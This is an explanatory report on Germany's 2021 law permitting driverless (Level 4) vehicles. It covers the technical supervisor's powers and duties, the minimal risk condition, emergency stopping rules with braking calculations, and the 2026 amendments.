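# Germany's Level 4 driving law: remote technical supervision of cars without a driver

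## What the law allows and who has which job

Germany has allowed motor vehicles without a driver on its public roads since 28 July 2021. Sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act set the conditions (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909). In outline, the vehicle must be able to drive itself within an area that an authority has approved, stop itself when it cannot go on, and keep a radio link to a human technical supervisor. The supervisor can switch the driving function off and permit particular maneuvers, but does not steer and need not watch the journey.

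The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, which was responsible for the legislation, had transport services in mind more than private cars. Its examples include shuttles, small buses on a fixed route, trips between two distribution centers, on-demand services in off-peak hours, the first or last mile of a trip or delivery, and cars that park themselves. When the federal government (Bundesregierung) estimated costs in its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), it assumed that no private citizen would keep such a vehicle in the foreseeable future. It put the yearly cost of compliance at about 10.5 million euros for commercial operators and 300,000 euros for manufacturers.

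### Level 3 and Level 4

Engineers and regulators commonly classify driving automation on a scale from the engineering association SAE International, which runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere and always). The German rules concern Levels 3 and 4, which differ in who must act when the system reaches its limit.

At Level 3, the system drives in certain situations, but a person in the driving seat must take over when the system can no longer cope and prompts them. The driver usually gets a few seconds' warning, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the parliament's research services, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. At Level 4, the system must bring the vehicle to a safe state itself when it reaches its limit, for example by stopping at the roadside. It may still call for a human, but the vehicle stops on its own if nobody reacts, according to the Federal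 Ministry for Digital and Transport.

Germany legislated for Level 3 before Level 4, in an act that took effect on 21 June 2017. Since then, Sections 1a and 1b of the Road Traffic Act have let drivers turn away from the traffic and the controls while the system drives, as long as they stay alert enough to take over without delay. They must take over when the system prompts them, or when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using it no longer hold. Whoever activates the system is legally the driver, even while not steering.

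Level 3 has not become common. When the 2021 act passed, international rules limited it to motorways and speeds of up to 60 km/h, roughly traffic-jam conditions. Mercedes-Benz and BMW obtained approval for Level 3 systems in production cars. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, both announced in early 2026 that they would drop the systems because of high costs and weak demand.

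The 2021 act removed the need for a driver. Section 1d describes a vehicle that performs the driving task on its own, "without a person driving", within a defined operating area. Under Section 1e, the vehicle must be able to do this without permanent monitoring by the technical supervisor. The 2017 act requires a Level 3 system to warn the driver with "sufficient time reserve", and the 2021 act likewise requires a driverless vehicle to leave its supervisor a sufficient time reserve. Neither provision specifies a number of seconds.

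The terms in older German texts can mislead. For years the Road Traffic Act called Level 3 functions "highly or fully automated", although "high driving automation" is SAE's name for Level 4. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages read sections 1a and 1b of the Act as covering Level 3 only, yet a heading in the same paper uses "fully automated" for Level 4. The reliable term in the Act is "autonomous", which means that a vehicle needs no driver.

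### The four parties

When a car has no driver, others must take on each of the driver's jobs. Section 1f, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, names three parties for this, and the authorities are a fourth.

The manufacturer must assess the vehicle's risks, prove that its electronics and radio link are secure, write the operating manual, offer training to the people who will run the vehicle, and give a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the technical requirements.

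The holder (*Halter*), the person or company that keeps and operates the vehicle, must have it maintained, store the operating data, and ensure that the technical supervisor's tasks are done and that traffic rules not concerning the driving itself are followed.

The technical supervisor must evaluate the maneuvers that the vehicle proposes and approve the safe ones. The supervisor must also deactivate the driving function when the vehicle signals the need, assess the vehicle's reports on its own condition, and contact the passengers once the vehicle has entered the minimal risk condition.

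The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves the vehicle, the body responsible under state or federal law approves the operating area, and the registration office registers each vehicle for road use.

English summaries can mislead readers about the relation between holder and technical supervisor. The Library of Congress' *Germany*, a short August 2021 account of the act, describes the holder as acting as the technical supervisor, with the option of delegating the job. That fits the government's draft, which required the holder to "fulfil" the supervisor's tasks, but the enacted text only requires the holder to ensure that they are fulfilled. The difference matters to operators because a bus company can be a holder but cannot itself be a technical supervisor.

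Section 1d(3) defines the technical supervisor as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and release maneuvers for it. A control room, a piece of software, or the firm that runs either therefore cannot be the technical supervisor. The definition does not specify where that person must sit or require them to be looking at a screen.

Section 1d(4) defines the minimal risk condition as a state in which the vehicle, on its own initiative or the supervisor's, has brought itself to a standstill at the safest possible place and switched on its hazard lights. The purpose is to ensure the greatest possible safety for the occupants, other road users and third parties, with due regard to the surrounding traffic. On a narrow road with no shoulder, the safest place within reach may still be a traffic lane. The federal government's draft definition mentioned neither the standstill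 nor the hazard lights, and it did not include the occupants among the people to be protected.

A defined operating area is the "locally and spatially determined" public road space in which a vehicle may run once the other conditions are met. The holder defines the area and the authority then approves it, under the ordinance that fills in the details of the act, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022). Approval for one area does not extend to another. A vehicle that reaches the edge of its area must bring itself to the minimal risk condition, as it must after a technical fault.

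### Why there is a human, and why that human is not a driver

The law requires a human supervisor even if the vehicle can always stop itself, because someone may have to decide how it continues and look after any passengers once it has stopped. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the only way past crosses a solid line. A human driver would look, judge the risk and perhaps cross, but a driverless vehicle may not make that choice alone. Where it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, section 1e requires it to enter the minimal risk condition, propose a way of continuing, and send the supervisor enough data to decide on the proposal.

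Sections 1d to 1l provide only for remote assistance, in which a distant human advises the vehicle or gives it permission while it drives. Even when the supervisor specifies a maneuver, the vehicle performs it itself, and must not do so if the maneuver would endanger people. The legislator could instead have required a safety driver on board, ready to intervene at any time, but the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport expressly rejected this because it wanted regular service without such conditions or case-by-case exemptions. Another option was remote driving, in which a distant human steers and brakes. Germany dealt with that four years later in a separate ordinance of July 2025, which, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, lets a person take control of a vehicle from a distance.

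A Level 3 driver must notice obvious trouble even when the system gives no warning, but Section 1f places no such duty on the technical supervisor. The supervisor's duties to release a maneuver and to deactivate begin when the vehicle signals, the duty to judge the vehicle's condition concerns signals it has sent, and the duty to contact passengers begins once it has entered the minimal risk condition. This follows from the decision not to require permanent monitoring, because nobody can be bound to notice what they need not watch. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on the vehicle detecting its own limits. If it misjudges a situation and carries on, it sends no request, and the supervisor has no occasion to act.

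Treaty law was a further argument for keeping a human involved. Germany is a party to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and Article 8 of the Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. The German arrangement can be defended as close to this requirement because a natural person can end the journey at any moment and so keeps some control over the vehicle. However, the German act describes its vehicles as operating without a person driving and gives the supervisor neither steering wheel nor brake, so the supervisor can hardly count as the driver Article 8 requires. The question has mattered less since July 2022, when the act was a year old and a new Article 34 bis of the Convention entered into force. Under that article, the driver requirement is deemed met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and with national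 law on its operation.

European law posed a more immediate problem, which the German government raised at the start of its 2021 bill. Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which governs the approval of motor vehicles, always presupposes a driver who can fully control the vehicle, so it did not fit autonomous driving functions, which have no driver. The government proposed national rules to apply until the EU had common ones, and the ministry also called the act an interim solution.

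### From the bill of 2021 to the amendment of 2026

The bill passed through parliament in less than three months. The cabinet adopted the draft on 10 February 2021, and the government sent the bill to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on 9 March. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, commented on 26 March. The Bundestag's transport committee heard experts on 3 May and approved the bill on 19 May with changes from the governing parties. The Bundestag passed it the next day, the Bundesrat consented on 28 May, and the act entered into force on 28 July. Regular operation could not begin until the detailed rules on approval and staffing, set out in the AFGBV, took effect on 1 July 2022.

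A 2026 amendment to the ordinance (AFGBV) left the requirements for the technical supervisor in regular operation unchanged. The Deutscher Bundestag passed it on 26 March 2026 as part of the *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), which is dated 12 May 2026 and deals largely with digital driving licenses and parking enforcement. Article 8 of that law amends only section 16 of the AFGBV, which covers permits for test vehicles. The new wording no longer ties these permits to vehicle systems or parts and their "stages of development".

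The same act also amended some of sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act. The Bundesregierung's bill, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), sets out the changes, and the Bundestag passed this part of it unchanged. The only substantial change is to section 1e, which previously required an operating permit from the KBA for every driverless vehicle. It now also accepts a type approval under the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, or a comparable approval under other rules that apply in Germany. A vehicle with European approval must still meet the technical requirements of section 1e, including the link to a technical supervisor, and it still needs an approved operating area. Section 1i, on testing, received the same rewording as the ordinance, and the changes to sections 1j to 1l only update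 the names of federal ministries. The definitions in section 1d and the duties in section 1f are unchanged. Sections 1a and 1b now use only the term "automated" driving, which removes the confusing label for Level 3.

The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages still described the amendment as a draft on 28 May 2026, two weeks after the amendment's date. By 14 August, the government was citing it as the latest change to the Road Traffic Act in another bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (Bundesregierung, 2026). That bill would change how vehicle holders check the licenses of people who drive their vehicles, but it contains no proposals for vehicles without a driver.

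## How the vehicle must stop itself without help

A driverless vehicle has nobody on board who can take over, so its own equipment must be able to end the journey at any moment. Section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, lists the situations in which the vehicle must bring itself to the minimal risk condition without waiting for the technical supervisor. The triggers in the table come from the Act, and the right-hand column adds what the vehicle must detect for each one to work.

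| Number in section 1e(2) | Trigger | What the vehicle must detect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trip could continue only by breaking a traffic rule | The rules that apply on the spot, and the lack of any lawful way forward |
| 5 | A prescribed maneuver would endanger people | Who is near the intended path and where they are likely to move |
| 7 | The vehicle reaches a system limit | Conditions that its sensors or software cannot handle |
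| 7 | A technical fault impairs autonomous driving | Failures in its own equipment |
| 7 | The vehicle reaches the edge of the defined operating area | Its position relative to the approved roads |
| 8 | The supervisor or an occupant deactivates the driving function | A valid command |
| 10 | The radio link breaks off, or someone gains unauthorized access to it | Loss of the connection, or an intrusion |

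### What each trigger demands of the vehicle

To apply number 3, the vehicle must know the traffic rules at every point of its route. Annex 1 of the ordinance (AFGBV) issued by the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires it to recognize speed limits, traffic lights, signs, signals from police officers and temporary lanes at roadworks. It must also allow for markings that are worn, missing or left over from an earlier layout. The vehicle will stop needlessly if it applies the rules too strictly, and will drive across a solid line if it fails to detect it.

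To meet number 5, the vehicle must detect road users, bystanders, animals and objects around it and predict how they will move (section 3(8) of the ordinance). It must assume that other moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. The vehicle will often already be stationary when it rejects a prescribed maneuver, in which case it stays where it is.

Some of the three triggers in number 7 are much harder to handle than others. The edge of the operating area is on a map, so the vehicle can plan a stop before reaching it. Self-monitoring, described below, covers faults. A system limit is harder, because the vehicle has to detect that it is reaching the limit of its own abilities. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed it, such as road type, weather and time of day. A car may leave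 this domain while still on an approved road, for example when light rain turns heavy.

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) write in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that a system that fails to detect it has left the domain might still be able to drive but not to perform a minimal risk maneuver. If a fault then occurs, a safe stop could depend on luck. They also note that a vehicle could cross back and forth over a limit set as a single number, such as 90% humidity, many times in a short period.

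Deactivation does not require anyone to judge the surroundings first. The federal government's 2021 bill gave this power only to the supervisor, and the enacted text extended it to the occupants. Whoever gives the command, the vehicle must still bring itself to the minimal risk condition, so a passenger who presses the button in the middle of a junction does not force it to stop there.

Number 10 requires a radio link that is "sufficiently stable" and protected against unauthorized interference. The ordinance also requires encryption based on open, established standards. But the Act does not specify how long an interruption must last before it counts as a break. Depending on how strictly it is read, the vehicle would have to stop at every brief gap in coverage or could drive on for some time with no supervisor in reach. If a mobile network fails across a district, every driverless vehicle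 that depends on it there must stop at about the same time. An intruder who cannot steer a vehicle may still be able to strand it, since a detected intrusion is also a reason to stop.

### From "greatest possible safety" to a standstill

All of these triggers lead to the minimal risk condition, which parliament redefined before it passed the act. In the federal government's bill, the definition in section 1d(4) required only the greatest possible traffic safety. The duty to turn on the hazard lights and stop at the safest possible place was in section 1e(2) number 7, so it covered only system limits, technical faults and the edge of the operating area. A vehicle that had lost its radio link also had to enter the minimal risk condition, but the bill did not expressly require it to stop.

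The enacted text moved the requirements to choose a place, stop there and switch on the hazard lights into the definition of the minimal risk condition, so they now apply whatever triggers it. A vehicle that creeps along its lane until the radio link returns has not reached that condition. The change also made compliance easier to check, because Section 1g obliges the holder to store the vehicle's position, speed and light status when operation is disrupted. An investigator can therefore establish where the vehicle stopped and whether its hazard lights were on.

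The definition leaves the choice of stopping place open. It sets no maximum distance or time for reaching one, and it does not rank a lay-by above a hard shoulder or a hard shoulder above the edge of a lane. It also does not specify how to weigh a poor place nearby against a better one farther on, when driving there carries its own risk.

According to the government's explanatory memorandum to the bill, the vehicle would react appropriately to the traffic situation, for example by stopping at the next possible opportunity rather than beginning emergency braking. Its behavior depends partly on the severity of the fault, so failing brakes would justify a stop close by, while a vehicle approaching the edge of its operating area could look for a better place to stop.

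The memorandum explains the bill's definition, which did not yet contain the words "safest possible place". The next opportunity to stop and the safest place can be hundreds of meters apart. A manufacturer can cite the memorandum to justify programming the vehicle to stop at the next opportunity, or the Act to justify having it drive on to a lay-by. The Act has more authority, but the word "possible" allows the vehicle's condition to be considered, so the two approaches may often produce the same result.

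### Self-monitoring and the emergency driving function

The Act requires the vehicle to stop after a fault, and the ordinance regulates how it must detect the fault and how it may then drive. Under number 5 of Annex 1, the vehicle must permanently monitor all the equipment it needs for the driving task. If equipment necessary for taking part in traffic safely is impaired, the monitoring must put the vehicle into the minimal risk condition.

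Further duties depend on whether the vehicle has a steering wheel and pedals. A vehicle without them must collect and store technical data for the monitoring and immediately report any impairment to the supervisor. A vehicle with them must prevent anyone from reactivating autonomous driving while the impairment persists, so that a person on board cannot clear a warning and let the vehicle drive on with the same fault.

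A vehicle does not always have to end its trip when its performance drops. When weather, the surroundings or the road impair the sensors, or when parts age, the vehicle must take measures to offset the added risk. It must choose its path and speed so that it still meets the safety requirements, slowing to a standstill if necessary. If fog impairs a shuttle's cameras, for example, the shuttle could drive more slowly and stop only when that is no longer enough.

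Self-monitoring can detect a broken sensor or a failed computer, but it may not detect an error when working equipment misclassifies a cyclist as a signpost. The ordinance deals with such errors mainly before the vehicle enters service. The manufacturer must identify the dangerous scenarios the vehicle could meet, assess them, and either define how the vehicle behaves in them or improve the system. The protection depends on how complete that list is, and the ordinance requires statistical evidence from validation drives or other recorded driving that it is sufficiently complete.

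Number 3 of Annex 1 prescribes an emergency driving function (*Notfahrfunktion*) that a vehicle must use when a defect requires it to enter the minimal risk condition. The vehicle may then drive only at walking pace and with its hazard lights on. The speed limit does not apply while the vehicle needs to brake from its normal driving speed. In practice, the vehicle brakes to walking pace, drives slowly to the chosen place and stops.

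The limit applies only when a defect triggers the stop. A vehicle that stops because it has reached the edge of its area, or because the supervisor has deactivated it, may drive to a suitable place at normal speed. If the vehicle's own radio transmitter breaks, that is plausibly a defect, and the limit would apply. If the mobile network fails, the vehicle is intact and the limit does not apply, although the two failures may be hard to tell apart from inside the vehicle.

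The provision regulates speed and lights but does not specify whether the emergency function needs its own sensors and computers. If the function shares cameras and processors with the main driving system, a defect there could disable both. The ordinance leaves the solution to the manufacturer, whose safety concept must show how the equipment reacts to failures and may include fallback systems.

### How much road and time a stop takes

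A vehicle traveling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) and a time of *v*/*a*. At 50 km/h, *v* is 13.9 m/s.

The ordinance contains two useful values for *a*. Vehicles that carry standing or unbelted passengers may not exceed 2.4 m/s² in regular operation unless the risks justify it, for instance when everyone on board is wearing a belt. The other value, 6 m/s², is the braking rate assumed for all other driverless vehicles in a test where another vehicle cuts in ahead, not a limit on how hard they may brake.

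Braking at 2.4 m/s², the vehicle stops in about 40 m and 5.8 seconds. At 6 m/s², it needs about 16 m and 2.3 seconds. These figures exclude the time the brakes take to respond and build up force. The response times that the ordinance assumes for the cut-in test would add roughly 2 m to the first distance and 3.5 m to the second.

A bus with standing passengers thus needs two and a half times as much road to stop as a car that brakes at 6 m/s². If the trigger occurs 30 m before a lay-by, the car can still stop there, but the bus will overshoot it unless it brakes harder than its usual limit. Passengers could fall if it does, so the vehicle has to compare that risk with the risk of stopping farther along.

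Suppose the nearest lay-by is 300 m ahead. A vehicle without a defect can continue at 50 km/h and brake at 2.4 m/s² at the end. It arrives after about 25 seconds, hardly disturbing traffic.

If the same vehicle has a defect, it must first slow to walking pace. Annex 1 doesn't specify that speed, so the calculation assumes 6 km/h. The vehicle brakes for about five seconds over 40 m, then drives the remaining 260 m at walking pace. This takes roughly 2 minutes and 40 seconds, and for most of that time other drivers approach from behind 44 km/h faster than the vehicle is moving.

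The vehicle could instead stop in its lane after about six seconds. It would no longer be driving with a defect, but would block the lane until someone moved it. Whether the long crawl is better depends on the kind of defect and the traffic behind, which the vehicle can estimate from its own data, and on how soon help could arrive, for which it has no sensor.

### When the stopped vehicle is itself a hazard

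Stopping ends the danger from a vehicle that can no longer drive properly, but it also leaves an obstacle on the road. On a motorway, in a tunnel, in a junction or on a route that ambulances need, the obstacle may be the greater danger. Section 14(3) of the ordinance addresses this danger by requiring the immediate removal of a vehicle whose minimal risk condition endangers traffic.

The law's main protection against a dangerous stop is that the vehicle may not stop just anywhere. If a vehicle without a defect loses its radio link in the middle of a junction, it should clear the junction before stopping. Driving another 30 m at 50 km/h takes about two seconds. The rule protects less well when a defect has slowed the vehicle. At 6 km/h, the same 30 m takes 18 seconds, during which the vehicle is crossing the path of other traffic.

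Higher speeds make the problem worse, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. From 80 km/h, a vehicle that brakes at 2.4 m/s² needs about 103 m to stop. If there is a hard shoulder, the vehicle can steer onto it while slowing down. Where there is none, as at many motorway roadworks, a defective vehicle must either stop in a lane or drive along it at walking pace. The ordinance exempts only the necessary braking from the walking-pace limit, with no exception for a vehicle that could reach the next exit at a moderate speed. In a tunnel with the next emergency bay 600 m away, reaching the bay at walking pace would take six minutes.

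While driving, the vehicle must recognize emergency vehicles and may leave its lane to let them pass. But once it is in the minimal risk condition, a vehicle without conventional controls can leave that condition only if the supervisor initiates this, so it cannot pull aside for an ambulance on its own. If it stopped because the radio link broke, the supervisor cannot help remotely until the link returns.

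The approval of operating areas can also help with this problem. An authority may approve an area only if the operation does not impair the safety and flow of traffic there, and a manufacturer can exclude roads from the vehicle's use as a safety measure. A tunnel without emergency bays, for example, need not be part of any area. This works for hazards known when the authority decides, but it gives little protection against roadworks or an accident that narrows the road later.

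Brettin and colleagues go further, arguing that a vehicle that merely stops, without analyzing its surroundings, is not performing a minimal risk maneuver, even if it happens to end up in a minimal risk condition. They also distinguish this condition from a safe state, since the smallest risk available at a given moment may still exceed the risk that society accepts. The German definition has the same weakness, because it requires the greatest possible safety but sets no minimum level of safety that a stop must meet.

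Part of their evidence is an earlier simulation by several members of the group, in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line while another car follows. They varied the braking rate and the following driver's reaction time. A rear-end collision was likely even when the car braked only as hard as a human driver would, and they concluded that the strategy can count as unsafe under their assumptions. They also quote the British Standards Institution's 2023 guide on remote operation, which describes a straight-line stop as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

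The simulation concerns remote driving and blind braking, whereas a vehicle that meets section 1e must analyze its surroundings and look for a safe place to stop. The simulation therefore does not show that a stop under the German rules is equally dangerous. Its finding applies most directly when the vehicle's analysis has failed, for instance because the defect affects the sensors or the vehicle has left the conditions its manufacturer designed it for.

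The 2026 paper is mainly concerned with the latter case. A driverless car reaches a construction site that it cannot handle, a remote human helps it through, and the connection fails halfway. The car must then stop itself, using the same system that could not handle the site. It might hit a construction worker or another vehicle, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

Brettin and colleagues find number 7 of section 1e(2) unclear on this point. Taken literally, it requires a vehicle at its system limit to stop instead of continuing with remote help. The ordinance partly resolves this by having the vehicle stop first and the supervisor then help it leave the minimal risk condition. Section 1e(3) also allows the supervisor to prescribe a maneuver when the vehicle cannot manage alone, but it relaxes only numbers 1 to 4, so on its wording the duty to stop at a system limit remains.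 The drive that follows is still risky under both provisions, because if the link breaks among the traffic cones, number 10 requires the vehicle to stop again in surroundings it has already failed to handle.

Their remedy is to permit remote help only where the vehicle can still perform a minimal risk maneuver without any connection. A separate system built only for this maneuver would carry it out. In their example, the automated driving system can handle only dry weather, the stopping system can also handle rain, and neither can handle snow. A person could then help the vehicle remotely in the rain, but an authority might refuse to let it operate in winter.

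Using a separate system for the minimal risk maneuver has drawbacks, which its proponents acknowledge. A system that can stop a vehicle safely without a human to fall back on is itself a Level 4 system, and it would have to work in exactly those situations that proved too difficult for the main one. The idea also departs from the international standard ISO 23793-1, which treats the maneuver as a function of the automated driving system rather than of separate equipment.

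The paper is a preprint that presents a concept and no road tests. One of its four authors works for Vay, a company that operates remotely driven cars. The proposal would spare such companies from proving a near-perfect radio connection, but it would also restrict where they may drive. It answers the objection only in part, because it ensures that the vehicle can stop but leaves the quality of the stopping place to future research. For tunnels and ambulance routes, the German rules still rely on the vehicle's choice of stopping place, the boundaries of the approved area and how quickly someone can move the vehicle away.

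## What the supervisor may decide and what the vehicle may refuse

The German law is often summarized as allowing the technical supervisor only to approve or deny what the vehicle proposes. The federal government (Bundesregierung) gave a similar description in spring 2021, when the Bundesrat wanted stricter liability for supervisors. The government replied that supervisors could intervene only when the vehicle requested it, and could then only release maneuvers the vehicle had proposed or deactivate the vehicle.

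The Act lets supervisors do more than approve maneuvers that the vehicle proposes. Under section 1e(3), they can also specify a maneuver that the vehicle has not proposed, and under section 1e(2), number 8, they can deactivate the vehicle at any time, with or without a request from the vehicle. Both powers were already in the bill when the government defended it by arguing that a supervisor has far less control than a driver. That remains true even with these powers, because the supervisor never steers or brakes.

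### Three powers

| Power | Provision | What the supervisor does | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maneuver release | Section 1e(2) number 4 | Permits a maneuver that the vehicle has proposed | Carries it out |
| Prescribed maneuver | Section 1e(3) | Specifies a maneuver | Checks it, then carries it out or refuses |
| Deactivation | Section 1e(2) number 8 | Orders the end of autonomous driving | Finds a place to stop and stops there |

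Number 4, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, applies when the vehicle proposes a maneuver that would break a traffic rule. A supervisor who disagrees with the proposal withholds the release, and the vehicle stays where it is. The supervisor has no separate power to deny a proposal.

Section 1e(3) covers "other impairments" that keep the vehicle from managing the driving task alone. In its memorandum to the 2021 bill, the federal government expected these to arise mostly when the vehicle is already standing safely but cannot determine whether a maneuver is permissible. Its examples include a faulty traffic light stuck on red and a slow drive from the hard shoulder to the next lay-by to let passengers out. It excluded brief disturbances during driving, which the vehicle must handle alone everywhere in its operating area. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on the supervisor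 to get its vehicle through a difficult merge.

The law is less clear on whether every vehicle must accept maneuvers prescribed by the supervisor. Section 1e(3) requires equipment that lets the supervisor specify them, but its wording presents this as an additional way to meet numbers 1 to 4 of section 1e(2). According to the federal government, the vehicle should at least propose maneuvers itself, and the supervisor should be able to prescribe them "where possible". A control room's options may therefore depend on the vehicle, and a holder should find out what they are before buying.

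The ordinance issued by the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr is stricter for holders. To have an operating area approved, they must prove that deactivation and the release of maneuvers under section 1e(3) are assured there at all times. They may be unable to prove this if even one stretch of road lacks radio coverage.

Deactivation is the simplest of the three powers. A supervisor who sees smoke on a camera image can end the journey without waiting for a signal from the vehicle.

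The Bundesrat's comments, which the Bundesregierung published with its reply, describe a borderline case in which the supervisor sits inside a vehicle that still has a steering wheel and pedals. If the supervisor took the wheel, they would become an ordinary driver, and the liability rules could change within seconds. Someone who steers remotely falls under the separate remote driving rules of 2025.

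### The vehicle's veto

Number 5 of section 1e(2) requires the vehicle to refuse a prescribed maneuver that would endanger people. Number 14.1 of Annex 1 to the ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr also covers this requirement.

The German government linked the veto to number 2 of the same section, which requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. Supervisors therefore cannot make the vehicle put a pedestrian at risk to clear a traffic jam. The Act gives them no way to overrule a refusal, but they can prescribe a different maneuver or send someone to the vehicle.

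Number 5 lets the vehicle refuse a prescribed path only to protect people. It does not apply if the path would scrape a parked car, although the accident-avoidance system must still try to prevent the damage. It also does not let the vehicle refuse a path because it would break traffic rules, since a supervisor could then never send a vehicle past a stuck red light.

Number 5 also mentions only prescribed maneuvers, not those that the vehicle proposed and the supervisor released. This makes little practical difference because section 3(8) of the ordinance requires the vehicle to brake or swerve to avoid people in either case.

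The supervisor can stop the vehicle, and the vehicle can also stop on its own. A vehicle without conventional controls can start moving again only if the supervisor initiates the restart and the vehicle's own check shows that the way is safe.

Requiring both the supervisor and the vehicle to approve a maneuver lets fewer dangerous maneuvers through but also blocks more safe ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that each wrongly accepts 1 in 100 dangerous maneuvers and that their errors are independent. Only 1 dangerous maneuver in 10,000 then gets past both. But if each also wrongly rejects 5 in 100 safe maneuvers, almost 10 in 100 safe maneuvers are blocked (1 − 0.95² = 9.75%), and the vehicle stays in the road unnecessarily.

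The supervisor's errors are unlikely to be independent of the vehicle's, because the supervisor judges from data that the vehicle sends. If a parked van hides a child from the vehicle's cameras, the supervisor cannot see the child either. The supervisor's check is most useful when the vehicle has recorded something but misinterpreted it, since a human may recognize what the software did not.

### Where these powers fit among forms of remote assistance

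Engineers classify remote assistance by what the human contributes. In one form, which corresponds to a maneuver release, the human chooses among paths the vehicle has calculated. In another, which corresponds to a prescribed maneuver, the human sets points or draws a path for the vehicle to follow. In a third, the human corrects the vehicle's perception, for example by marking an object in the road as an empty plastic bag.

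The Act does not provide for this third form. A supervisor could try to get the same result by prescribing that the vehicle drive over the bag. But if the vehicle has mistaken the bag for a child, number 5 obliges it to refuse, and the Act provides no way to correct the mistake.

The Act also leaves open how detailed a prescribed maneuver may be. "Pass on the left" would qualify, and so might a path specified to within a few centimeters. The supervisor's work resembles remote driving more as instructions become more detailed and frequent, but it remains remote assistance as long as the vehicle carries out the maneuver itself and can refuse it.

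### The four duties in section 1f(2)

Under number 1, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the supervisor must evaluate an alternative maneuver and release it once three conditions are met. The vehicle must have indicated the maneuver, its data must allow the supervisor to judge the situation, and the maneuver must not endanger traffic safety.

The bill contained only the first two conditions and did not mention evaluation. Read literally, it obliged supervisors to release a maneuver as soon as they could judge it, even if they judged it dangerous. The Bundesrat objected that leaving the vehicle in place might be the only way to prevent a collision. The federal government agreed that the wording needed attention, and the enacted text includes the evaluation and the third condition.

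When all three conditions are met, the supervisor must release the maneuver, so a control room with a policy of refusing every crossing of a solid line would breach number 1. The provision is less suited to maneuvers prescribed by the supervisor, because it assumes that the vehicle has indicated one. It does not expressly require supervisors to devise a maneuver themselves.

Number 2 requires the supervisor to deactivate the driving function without delay when the vehicle signals the need. It sets no further conditions, so the supervisor has nothing to evaluate. The duty is slightly odd because the vehicle must already stop itself at a system limit or after a serious fault. The Act does not specify when a vehicle would signal for deactivation instead. The signal may be most useful as a backup when it is doubtful that the vehicle can stop itself.

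Number 3 requires the supervisor to evaluate the vehicle's signals about its own condition and, where necessary, take measures to keep traffic safe. This calls for more judgment than number 2. If a shuttle reports a dirty sensor and continues at a lower speed, the supervisor has to decide whether slowing down is enough or whether to deactivate the shuttle.

Under number 4, when the vehicle enters the minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and take whatever measures are needed to keep traffic safe. According to the German government, this duty applies whoever caused the stop. The supervisor should tell passengers what has happened and how to behave, make sure that the vehicle does not obstruct traffic, and call the emergency services if necessary. The supervisor may also have to speak to other road users or the police. The government's list includes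 switching on the hazard lights, but the enacted definition of the minimal risk condition assigns that task to the vehicle.

The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicles continuously. The German government called the task an *Evidenzkontrolle*, a check limited to what is evident. But the supervisor must be ready to act at any time, and may supervise several vehicles only if able to fulfil these duties for each one.

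### A van blocks the lane

The delivery van mentioned earlier shows how the powers and duties work together. It stands in the lane of a two-way street, and the only way past it crosses a solid line. If all goes well, the driverless vehicle gets past in six steps:

1. The vehicle finds no lawful way forward, stops behind the van and switches on its hazard lights.
2. It proposes to pass on the left, using the oncoming lane.
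3. It sends the supervisor data about the street and the traffic.
4. The supervisor evaluates the proposal and releases it.
5. The vehicle checks that the path is still clear.
6. It drives past the van, returns to its lane and continues.

Steps 3 and 5 are harder than they look. Suppose the vehicle needs 30 m of the oncoming lane and drives at 10 km/h. It will be in that lane for about 11 seconds, and an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 150 m in that time. The supervisor therefore needs to see at least 150 m of clear road beyond the point where the vehicle returns to its lane, but the van blocks part of the view. If the data do not show enough of the road, the second condition in number 1 is not met and the supervisor has no duty to release the maneuver.

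The picture also becomes outdated quickly. If five seconds pass between the image and the release, an oncoming car will be almost 70 m closer. The supervisor can judge whether the maneuver makes sense, but only the vehicle can detect whether the lane is free when it sets off.

The Act does not specify how long the vehicle should wait before treating the van as an obstacle. A human driver would often wait half a minute for the van to move. A vehicle that enters the minimal risk condition immediately may need a supervisor for no good reason, and if it has no conventional controls, it cannot continue after the van drives off until the supervisor gets it moving.

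If the supervisor refuses the proposal, perhaps because the street curves behind the van, the vehicle stays in the minimal risk condition. The Bundesrat observed that this situation also requires a decision, because the stationary vehicle may endanger traffic. The supervisor must contact any passengers and consider how to secure the vehicle or have it moved. The vehicle also remains stopped if it receives no answer.

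The supervisor might instead prescribe another path, such as one through empty parking bays on the right. The vehicle checks this path and, if a cyclist is approaching along it, refuses and remains stationary.

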